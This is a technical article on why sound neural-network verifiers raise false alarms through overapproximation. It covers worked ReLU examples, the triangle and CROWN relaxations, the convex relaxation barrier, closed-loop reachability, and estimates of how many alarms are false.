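# False alarms from overapproximation in safety checking of learned systems

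## What a sound safety check says when it cannot prove safety

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot prove this when the set contains infinitely many inputs, as it usually does. Many verification programs, or verifiers, compute an overapproximation, which is a set simple enough to calculate with that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If every output in this set meets the condition, the network is safe. If some do not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any of those outputs. A false alarm occurs when someone treats this inconclusive result as a warning about a network that meets the condition.

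### Networks and specifications

Much of the research concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list V by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases B, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to every entry of the result:

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The output layer usually does the same without the ReLU. The weights and biases come from training and stay fixed afterwards. A ReLU is active when z is positive and passes z through unchanged; it is inactive when z is negative and outputs zero. Everything else in the network is linear. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is one linear function, and most questions about it are easy to answer. They are harder to answer for the full network because different inputs put the ReLUs in different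 states.

A specification defines which inputs matter and what condition their outputs must meet. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, write it as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ picks out the allowed inputs and Ψ is the condition on the output. The network N satisfies the pair if Ψ(N(x)) is true for every x that satisfies Φ. A single allowed input whose output breaks Ψ is a genuine counterexample and is enough to refute the specification.

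The usual specification for image classifiers is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition covers every image in which no pixel value changes by more than δ. The definition does not require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every input.

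Other specifications come from the job the network does. Katz and colleagues worked with an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

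Their third property concerns a head-on encounter. Φ holds for every input with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an intruder within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite), an own speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960. Ψ requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so the network must never advise carrying on when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing at over 1,900 feet per second. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations leaves inputs in between untested. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

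### Three answers, and which of them can be wrong

A verification run can end with a proof that the specification holds. It can end with a genuine counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Or it can end with neither, in which case the tool prints "unknown" or runs out of time, and the result is undecided. (Result files often have "unsat" for a specification that holds and "sat" for a violated one. The query describes the violation, so "unsat" means that no input fits the description.)

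A verifier is sound if it never reports that a violated specification holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a French verification tool, claim that it is both for ReLU networks, with bounds that always enclose the true outputs. A complete verifier can still run out of time before it reaches an answer. Reluplex is complete, but it timed out on four of the 45 networks for one ACAS Xu property and on the only network tested for another.

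Soundness makes the errors run in one direction, and the argument takes only a few lines. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, set it out for local robustness. Let y be the label of the original input and y′ some other label. The true worst-case margin is

l\* = max over allowed x′ of [ f(x′)_{y′} − f(x′)_y ],

the most by which the score of the wrong label can exceed the score of the right one. The input is robust if l\* is negative for every y′. Computing l\* exactly is hard, so a relaxed verifier maximises the same expression over a larger and simpler set. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so the relaxed result L satisfies L ≥ l\*. If L is below zero, l\* must be below zero as well, and the proof is good. If L is zero or more, l\* could lie on either side. Suppose l\* is −0.3 and L comes out at +0.1: the input is robust, and the verifier cannot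 show it.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, make the same point with a simplified network N̄ whose output is never below that of the real network N. If N̄(x) ≤ c for every allowed input x, then N(x) ≤ c too. An allowed x with N̄(x) > c but N(x) ≤ c is a spurious counterexample. It violates the specification in N̄, but running N on x shows that the real network satisfies it.

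Truth and verdict can combine in four ways, and two research communities attach opposite names to them.

| In truth the specification | The bounds | What the tool prints | Name if a proof counts as "positive" (Maleki and Adibi) | Name if a warning counts as "positive" (bug-finding tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | prove it | "holds" | true positive | true negative |
| holds | fail to prove it | "unknown" or a timeout | false negative | false positive |
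| does not hold | fail to prove it | "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if the search finds none | true negative | true positive |
| does not hold | prove it | cannot happen with a sound verifier | false positive | false negative |

Maleki and Adibi treat the verifier as a test for robustness, so a robust input that it fails to certify is a "false negative", and there are no "false positives". Software engineers use analysis tools to find bugs, so they treat a warning as the positive result and call a warning about correct code a "false positive". Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a verification paper's "false negative" for a missed danger, when it means a safe input that was not certified. "False alarm", which Zhang and colleagues use for a reported violation that does not exist, has the same meaning under either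 convention.

### Where the alarm comes from

Modern verifiers seldom report a violation that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues describe approximate verifiers as raising false alarms, which is accurate for a tool's internal steps but seldom for its final answer. The rules of the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, strongly discourage false reports. When tools disagree, a "violated" answer stands only if it comes with a valid input, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

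Tools still sometimes report violations falsely. One entrant, an early-stage tool named Agate, had 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that processed the counterexamples. That bug had nothing to do with coarse bounds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and solved 3,164 cases.

Coarse bounds can instead lead a checker to answer "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal contest entrant, first runs a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which follows gradients to search for a violation. If the attack finds nothing, the tool computes bounds once, without splitting the problem into smaller ones, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too coarse to prove safety. The three best tools settled all 186 of the contest's ACAS Xu cases, finding that 139 specifications hold and 47 do not. SuperSimple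 proved 54, refuted 38 and left 94 open. Of those 94 specifications, 85 hold (139 − 54).

SuperSimple printed nothing false on those 94 cases. But if a company used it in a release script that blocked every network without a proof, the script would block 132 of the 186 cases, including 85 with nothing wrong. The false alarm arises when a person or a script treats "not proved" as "unsafe". Blocking may well be the right policy for an aircraft, but it is a mistake to record the block as evidence of a defect.

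Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. An input without a proof counts against the network, whatever the reason. Maleki and Adibi point out that the figure therefore depends on the tightness of the verifier as well as the robustness of the model.

### How far to trust "proved"

The one-way argument applies to a verifier's mathematical method, but the software may not implement that method correctly. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of 26 networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed fixable bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three established verifiers based on sound methods.

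A more stubborn problem is that deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, while solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the reasons for a new specification language. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited it by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic operations, and then behave in ways the verifier's bounds did not cover. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result gives little evidence of how often an ordinary network violates a property that was proved for it. It does mean that "a sound check never misses a violation" is a claim about the idealised network, and that the case the table lists as impossible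 can occur in deployment.

Rounding also makes counterexamples less certain. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a specification, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it meets the original specification with no tolerance.

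### Why anyone accepts the errors

Exact answers are expensive. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a proposed violation is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of n clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false terms with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

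1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1 and equals 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. In the idealised case of inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast way to decide what the network can output would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

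The original proof had gaps. For instance, it assumed that a violating input can always be written down compactly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof by guessing the state of each ReLU instead of the input. This leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The hardness thus comes from the number of combinations of ReLU states, up to 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

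In this setting, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A violation can be proved by giving the input that causes it, but no equally short proof works in general for showing that none exists. This helps explain why contest organisers can demand a counterexample for every "violated" result but still take "holds" results largely on trust. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of "holds" as a longer-term goal.

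Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify. Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. Larger networks remain harder. The proposer of one 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each question. It timed out on 2,994 questions overall, and on 14 per cent of those about one of the networks.

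A relaxed check avoids the combinations by replacing each ReLU with looser linear constraints. This leaves a linear program or an even easier computation, so the check finishes quickly whether or not it proves anything. Complete verifiers are built on such checks too. Most of the leading ones use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and runs a relaxed check on each.

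## How coarse bounds raise an alarm on a safe network

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to produce a false alarm. Let the input x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x),
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5),
y = h₁ − h₂.

The specification is y ≤ 0.6. When x is below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only h₁ is active, so y = x. Above 0.5, both are active, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.5, so the specification holds with 0.1 to spare. The network has only three linear pieces, so this is easy to see, but most of the bounds that verifiers compute are too loose to prove it.

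### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, works forward from the input and gives every quantity a lowest and a highest value. If x is in [−1, 1], then h₁ is in [0, 1] and h₂ is in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on y = h₁ − h₂ is the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂, or 1 − 0 = 1. The lower bound is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, but the proof fails because the upper bound of 1 is more than 0.6.

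An output of 1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The first happens only at x = 1 and the second only when x is at most 0.5, so no input satisfies both. The intervals allow the combination because they bound h₁ and h₂ separately, without recording that both depend on the same x.

The alarm also depends on how the weights express the function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions a ReLU network can express in such a way that a given method bounds them exactly. With the numbers of this example, one of their constructions becomes

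y = 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x)),

which has the same output as the worked network for every x. Here the inner ReLU is in [0, 1], so 0.5 minus it is in [−0.5, 0.5], the outer ReLU is in [0, 0.5], and y is in [0, 0.5]. The bounds are exact and the proof succeeds. Two networks that behave identically can get different results from the same verifier.

### The triangle relaxation

A better method tracks how each ReLU's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU computes h = max(0, z) and the verifier has already computed bounds l and u on z, so that l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, meaning it is active for some values of z and inactive for others. Its graph is a bent line from (l, 0) to (0, 0) to (u, u).

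A linear program cannot use a bent line as a constraint, because the set of points it searches must be convex: if two points are allowed, so is every point between them. The smallest convex set that contains the bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Its lower sides are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Its upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l), so the three constraints are

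h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₁, z is x itself, with l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For h₂, z is x − 0.5, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. The linear program makes h₁ − h₂ as large as these constraints permit. For any given x, that means putting h₁ on its upper line and h₂ on its lower sides:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5 and falls afterwards, so its maximum is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. This bound is tighter than 1 but still above 0.6. The solution x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.75, h₂ = 0 is a spurious counterexample. At x = 0.5 the real network has h₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.5, so the whole error of 0.25 comes from h₁. The program does rule out h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, the combination that gave the interval bound of 1, because h₁ = 1 now requires x = 1, where h₂ is at least 0.5.

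### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Finding l and u this way would take two linear programs per neuron, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. Faster methods keep one upper line and one lower line for each ReLU, so they can compute bounds by substitution alone. According to *Beta-CROWN* (2021), this can be orders of magnitude faster than solving linear programs, because it runs well on graphics processors. The upper line is the same as the triangle's. A single line, h ≥ a·z, with a slope a between 0 and 1, replaces the two lower sides. Any such slope is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

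A zonotope results from choosing a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Each quantity is then a sum of terms εᵢ that vary independently between −1 and 1. With ε₁ standing for x, the worked network becomes

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂,
h₂ = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃,
y = 0.1875 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.1875ε₃.

Both ReLU outputs contain ε₁, and half of its contribution to h₁ cancels in the subtraction. Interval bounds cannot capture this cancellation. The terms ε₂ and ε₃ are approximation errors, one from each unstable ReLU, and they do not cancel. In the worst case the remaining terms all add up, which gives y ≤ 0.875.

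DeepPoly and CROWN, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, do not require the two lines to be parallel. Both work backwards from the output, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps in full. The verifier starts with the output as an exact linear expression in the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the layer's weights, which introduces no error, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. It looks for the worst input only at the end, so contributions from the same input can cancel first.

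In the worked network h₁ has coefficient 1 and h₂ has coefficient −1. The upper bound on y therefore uses the lower line of h₂:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − a)x + 0.5 + 0.5a.

| Slope a of the lower line for h₂ | Upper bound on y at input x | Worst x | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 (zonotope) | 0.25x + 0.625 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | any | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5x | −1 | 1.5 |

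DeepPoly usually sets a to 0 or 1, whichever puts the line closer to the ReLU overall. For h₂ that is 0, because its z ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 and so extends further below zero than above it. The output bound is then 1, no better than with interval arithmetic, so the line that fits this neuron best does not give the best bound on the output.

α-CROWN, the method inside α,β-CROWN, instead treats a as a number to optimise. Up to a = 0.5 the bound on y is 1 − 0.5a, and beyond that it is 1.5a. Starting from 0, gradient steps raise the slope as long as the bound falls, and push it back if it goes past 0.5. The slope settles near 0.5 and the bound near 0.75. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that this is why a verifier has to optimise lower slopes even when it wants an upper bound: a negative coefficient brings the lower line into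 the calculation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps. Each step costs another full backward pass, but the verifier can stop after any of them, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

More steps cannot take the bound below 0.75. The line a·z is a weighted average of the triangle's lower sides, 0 and z, so it excludes no point in the triangle.

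### Where the looseness comes from

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists several sources of looseness, and each appears on a small scale in the worked network.

Verifiers lose correlations between neurons in the same layer. The inputs to the two ReLUs are x and x − 0.5, so the possible input pairs form a diagonal line segment. The verifier records only that the first input is in [−1, 1] and the second is in [−1.5, 0.5], which allows every pair in a square. Its linear bounds must therefore hold even at points like (1, −1.5), which no x produces and where h₁ − h₂ would be 1. If the bounds had to hold only on the segment, h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 would be valid.

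Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which occurs when the lines are not the best possible for the set the verifier has chosen. Geometric loss is worst when the allowed inputs form a ball, meaning that the specification limits the overall Euclidean distance from the original image instead of the change in each pixel. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. For an MNIST handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, they are 28 times as far.

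*SDP-CROWN* (2025) added the ball to the constraints, which can tighten the linear bounds by a factor of up to √n. But a layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and enclosing that in an upright ellipsoid adds a lot of empty space in the directions where the tilted one is thin. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and adjust the slopes to it. On five networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent over the best earlier methods. Because the networks were unchanged, every input that only the new method could certify had been a false alarm.

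Errors also compound from layer to layer. If we add a third ReLU to the worked network, h₃ = max(0, y − 0.6), its output is always 0 because y never exceeds 0.5. But a verifier that has only shown y ≤ 0.75 must treat h₃ as unstable, with values up to 0.15, and relax it too. If the next layer multiplies h₃ by 10, the error grows to 1.5.

Xue, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Tale of Two Approximations* (2023) that verifiers fit their lines to the range they have computed for a neuron, which can be much wider than its actual range. Finding the actual range is as hard as the verification problem itself. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers and smooth sigmoid functions instead of ReLUs. One output actually ranges from 0.127 to 0.392, but the computed range is 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72 per cent wider.

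Finally, each unstable neuron adds its own error. At z = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for h₁ and 0.375 for h₂. If x could vary only between −0.1 and 0.1, h₂ would always be inactive and the gap for h₁ would shrink to 0.05. Widening the set of allowed inputs thus makes more neurons unstable and enlarges each one's triangle. A count of alarms is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the input region, which the tester usually chooses.

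### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN all approximate each ReLU separately, using only the range of its own z. The triangle is the smallest convex set around a ReLU's graph, so no method of this kind can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that solving the dual of the optimisation problem leads to the same limit, and they ran a large experiment to measure how much it weakens verification on trained networks. In the worked network the limit is 0.75, so these methods can prove y ≤ 0.8, but they cannot prove y ≤ 0.6 in a single pass over the whole input range, however long they run.

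Rewriting the network can help, as the version with nested ReLUs showed, but it can't always make the bounds exact when there are two inputs. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. The usual encoding is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true value is 1. This failure is surprising because the function never decreases when an input increases, so its maximum over a box is always at the corner where both inputs are largest.

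The barrier applies to methods that look only at z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past it by relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For the maximum of two numbers, their formula includes the constraint

max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron. However, finding the one that a proposed solution violates most takes only linear time, so a program can add constraints as it needs them. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, built solvers that do this on graphics processors. The method cannot improve the worked network, though. Each of its ReLUs has a single input, and the formula then reduces to the triangle.

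### Relaxing several neurons together

The worked network needs a relaxation that covers both ReLUs at once. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (x, h₁, h₂) follows a bent path through (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5). The smallest convex set containing the path has these four points as its corners. A linear quantity such as h₁ − h₂ takes its largest value at a corner, and here the corner values are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. This gives y ≤ 0.5, which removes the false alarm. Baader and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network with a single hidden layer for which such multi-neuron relaxations are exact.

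The gain comes from using the relationship between the ReLUs' inputs. If the verifier used only the square of possible input pairs, the smallest convex set around both ReLUs would be no tighter than two separate triangles. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) identifies a case in which considering ReLUs in pairs is enough. It proves that, under some further conditions, a relaxation based on polynomial constraints is exact for a one-layer network if each undecided ReLU shares inputs with at most one other undecided ReLU. The worked network has this pattern, but a typical fully connected layer does not because all its neurons take the same inputs.

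It would be natural to hope that larger groups of neurons eventually give exact bounds for any network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they do not, and have since published proofs of their results in the proof-checking language Lean. Their opening example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer and its ReLUs map this square to a set U in the plane. U consists of a filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

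|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is a measure of distance from the point (1, 1). Its smallest value on U is 1. But (1, 1) is exactly halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains U also contains (1, 1), where the distance is 0. A specification that the output be at least 0.5 would hold, and no convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time could prove it, even if it treated all the neurons in each layer jointly.

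Constraints that span several layers would solve this example, but Mao and colleagues show that they do not solve the general problem. If a method can consider only a fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, then inserting enough layers that just copy their input between the two halves of the example prevents the method from considering both halves together. The error can then be arbitrarily large relative to the output. This is a stronger result than an arbitrarily large absolute error, which can be produced just by multiplying the output weights by a big number. The proofs show that such networks exist but do not estimate how common they are among trained networks.

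Convex relaxations can give exact bounds, but the exact ones are hard to compute. The smallest convex set around the whole network's input-output graph gives exact bounds. *(DNN)^2* (2026) starts from another exact convex formulation, which uses completely positive matrices, and has to loosen it so that a computer can solve it. Mao and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten so that a strong one-layer-at-a-time relaxation becomes exact. The rewrite adds ReLUs that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing the answer in advance. The practical remedy for loose bounds is branch and bound.

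Other recent results apply to every fast method, convex or not. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for ReLU networks at most four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1, deciding whether the output always stays within 1/8 of zero is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. The worked network also has one input and is even narrower. Depth makes the general problem hard, because each further layer can fold the input range and multiply the number of linear pieces. The paper also shows that even distinguishing a minimum output of zero from a large positive one is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every method that always finishes in polynomial time will therefore raise false alarms on some of these narrow networks.

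### Networks that control a physical system

A specification like the one for ACAS Xu covers a single decision, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of decisions, each of which changes the next input. The usual model is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where x_t is the state at time t, π is the network that controls the system, and f describes the physics. The verifier encloses all the states the system could reach after one step, uses that enclosure as the set of starting states for the next step, and repeats. Any states in the enclosure that the system cannot actually reach are therefore included in the calculations for every later step.

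Coarse bounds can raise a false alarm even without a network. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each starting between −1 and 1, and every time step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, roughly as position and velocity behave in an undamped spring. After one step, the starting square has become a diamond whose corners are √2 from the origin, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the verifier continues from this box, the box grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the real system has made a full turn and is back in the starting square, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. If the specification required both numbers to stay at or below 5, the verifier would raise an alarm at the fifth step, when the box extends to 5.7, although the real system never gets beyond 1.42. Each box is the smallest that contains the rotated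 previous box, so the error comes entirely from discarding the shape of the set between steps.

Carrying the exact relationships through all eight steps would avoid the problem, because eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full turn. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes a choice between two kinds of analysis for systems with neural controllers. "Concrete" analysis computes a new set after every step and usually adds uncertainty each time. "Symbolic" analysis encodes several steps as one larger problem, which gives tighter sets but scales badly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same two modes and calls the coarseness from repeated single steps "excess conservatism". The one-shot analysis in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) goes furthest and computes the reachable set for the whole time horizon at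 once.

Longer horizons take more computation because the controller's ReLUs add to the total again at every time step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) can represent the reachable set exactly, but the description grows with the total number of unstable ReLUs over all time steps. To limit this growth, the method scores the unstable ReLUs and replaces some of them with triangle relaxations, which brings back the approximation error that the exact representation avoids.

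Another compromise is shrink wrapping, which occasionally replaces a symbolic set and its accumulated error term with a new symbolic set that contains both. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) uses this method. The replacement may increase the error at first, but it reduces the error over a long run because later steps can again track how the variables depend on one another. The standard version, which wraps everything in a box, works poorly when there are many variables, so the paper proposes wrapping the physical variables separately from those of the controller's computation.

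A verifier can also avoid following the system through time. Li and colleagues describe an approach in which someone supplies a Lyapunov function V, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. If V falls after one step from every other state in a region that the system cannot leave, the system eventually settles at the resting state. The verifier checks only that one step, so no error accumulates.

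Coarse sets can still cause a false alarm here. The region normally has the form V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ, and its boundary is often curved, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets. Even a valid certificate V will often not fall everywhere in a box around the region, because the corners of the box lie outside the region. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the weaker condition that, for every x in the box, either V(x) > ρ or V falls.

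Without such a certificate, safety over an unlimited time horizon cannot be checked in general. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks of width four that repeatedly take their own output as input. Approximating the worst output to within any margin smaller than 1/4 is NP-hard when the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, and undecidable when it is unlimited, which means no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

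## Measuring what share of alarms is false

Hand-built networks prove that false alarms must sometimes occur, but they don't show how common these alarms are on trained networks. Counting them directly would require knowing which specifications hold, and the check raises an alarm exactly when it cannot establish that a specification holds. A tester can still bound the share of false alarms by running a stronger verifier and an attack on the same cases.

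### Two limits on an unknown share

Take a set of cases, each consisting of a network and a specification, and run a cheap sound check on all of them. Let C be the number of cases that the check fails to prove. These are the alarms. Now run a stronger sound verifier on them and let P be the number it proves. All of those alarms were false. Finally, let A be the number of alarms for which an attack or any other search finds a genuine counterexample. Those alarms were real. It follows that

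P / C ≤ share of alarms that are false ≤ (C − A) / C.

If the stronger verifier proves 40 out of 100 alarms false and an attack confirms that 25 are real, then between 40 and 75 per cent of the alarms are false. The width of this range, 35 percentage points, is the share of alarms still undecided. More computing time can narrow the range but cannot widen it.

Papers usually publish only totals. Suppose the cheap check leaves u₁ per cent of all cases unproved, the stronger verifier leaves u₂ per cent, and counterexamples exist for a per cent. The limits are then

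(u₁ − u₂) / u₁ and (u₁ − a) / u₁.

The lower limit is valid even if the stronger verifier fails to prove some cases that the faster one proves. The stronger verifier must then have cleared more alarms than the difference between the totals, so the limit is lower than it could be.

The method depends on sound proofs. If a verifier wrongly reports that a specification holds, a real violation would be counted as a false alarm. In the 2025 verification contest, for example, SobolBox estimated each network's output range by sampling, which cannot prove that a specification holds. Kaulen and colleagues list 1,122 specifications that it reported as holding. The number fell to 740 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to one millionth.

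### Handwritten digits, 2019

Salman and colleagues published figures that allow this calculation for several small networks on the MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. Their fast check computed linear bounds by substitution. Their exact solver, which had a time limit of one hour, used mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each unstable ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable. They also ran PGD attacks. The whole study, including a second experiment, used more than 22 years of processor time.

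One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and adversarial training, which means training on images altered by PGD attacks. At radius 0.1, the cheap relaxation left 71.34 per cent of the images uncertified and the exact solver left 34.37 per cent. Counterexamples existed for at least 16.25 per cent. The limits are therefore

(71.34 − 34.37) / 71.34 = 52 per cent and (71.34 − 16.25) / 71.34 = 77 per cent.

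There were alarms for 7,134 images. At least 3,697 were false, at least 1,625 were real, and 1,812 remained undecided. A current verifier would presumably resolve many of the undecided cases.

The same calculation gives very different results for other networks of this size. The last column of the table uses a different denominator, explained below.

| Training | Radius | Alarms from the cheap check | Not proved by the exact solver | Counterexample found | Share of alarms that are false | Share of robust images that raise an alarm |
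|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 35.11% | 13.48% | 10.16% | 62–71% | 25–28% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 48.67% | 20.43% | 36–73% | 53–70% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 99.39% | 94.04% | 53.37% | 5–46% | 90–99% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 13.40% | 5.78% | 4.18% | 57–69% | 8–10% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 34.37% | 16.25% | 52–77% | 56–66% |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 18.32% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 21% | 5% |
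| With the relaxation | 0.4 | 87.89% | 83.17% | 83.17% | 5% | 28% |

For networks trained with the relaxation, the exact solver always finished in time, so the lower and upper limits on the share of false alarms are equal. At radius 0.1 the share is 21 per cent, well below the lower limit for the adversarially trained network at the same radius. Training with the relaxation favours networks on which its bounds are tight.

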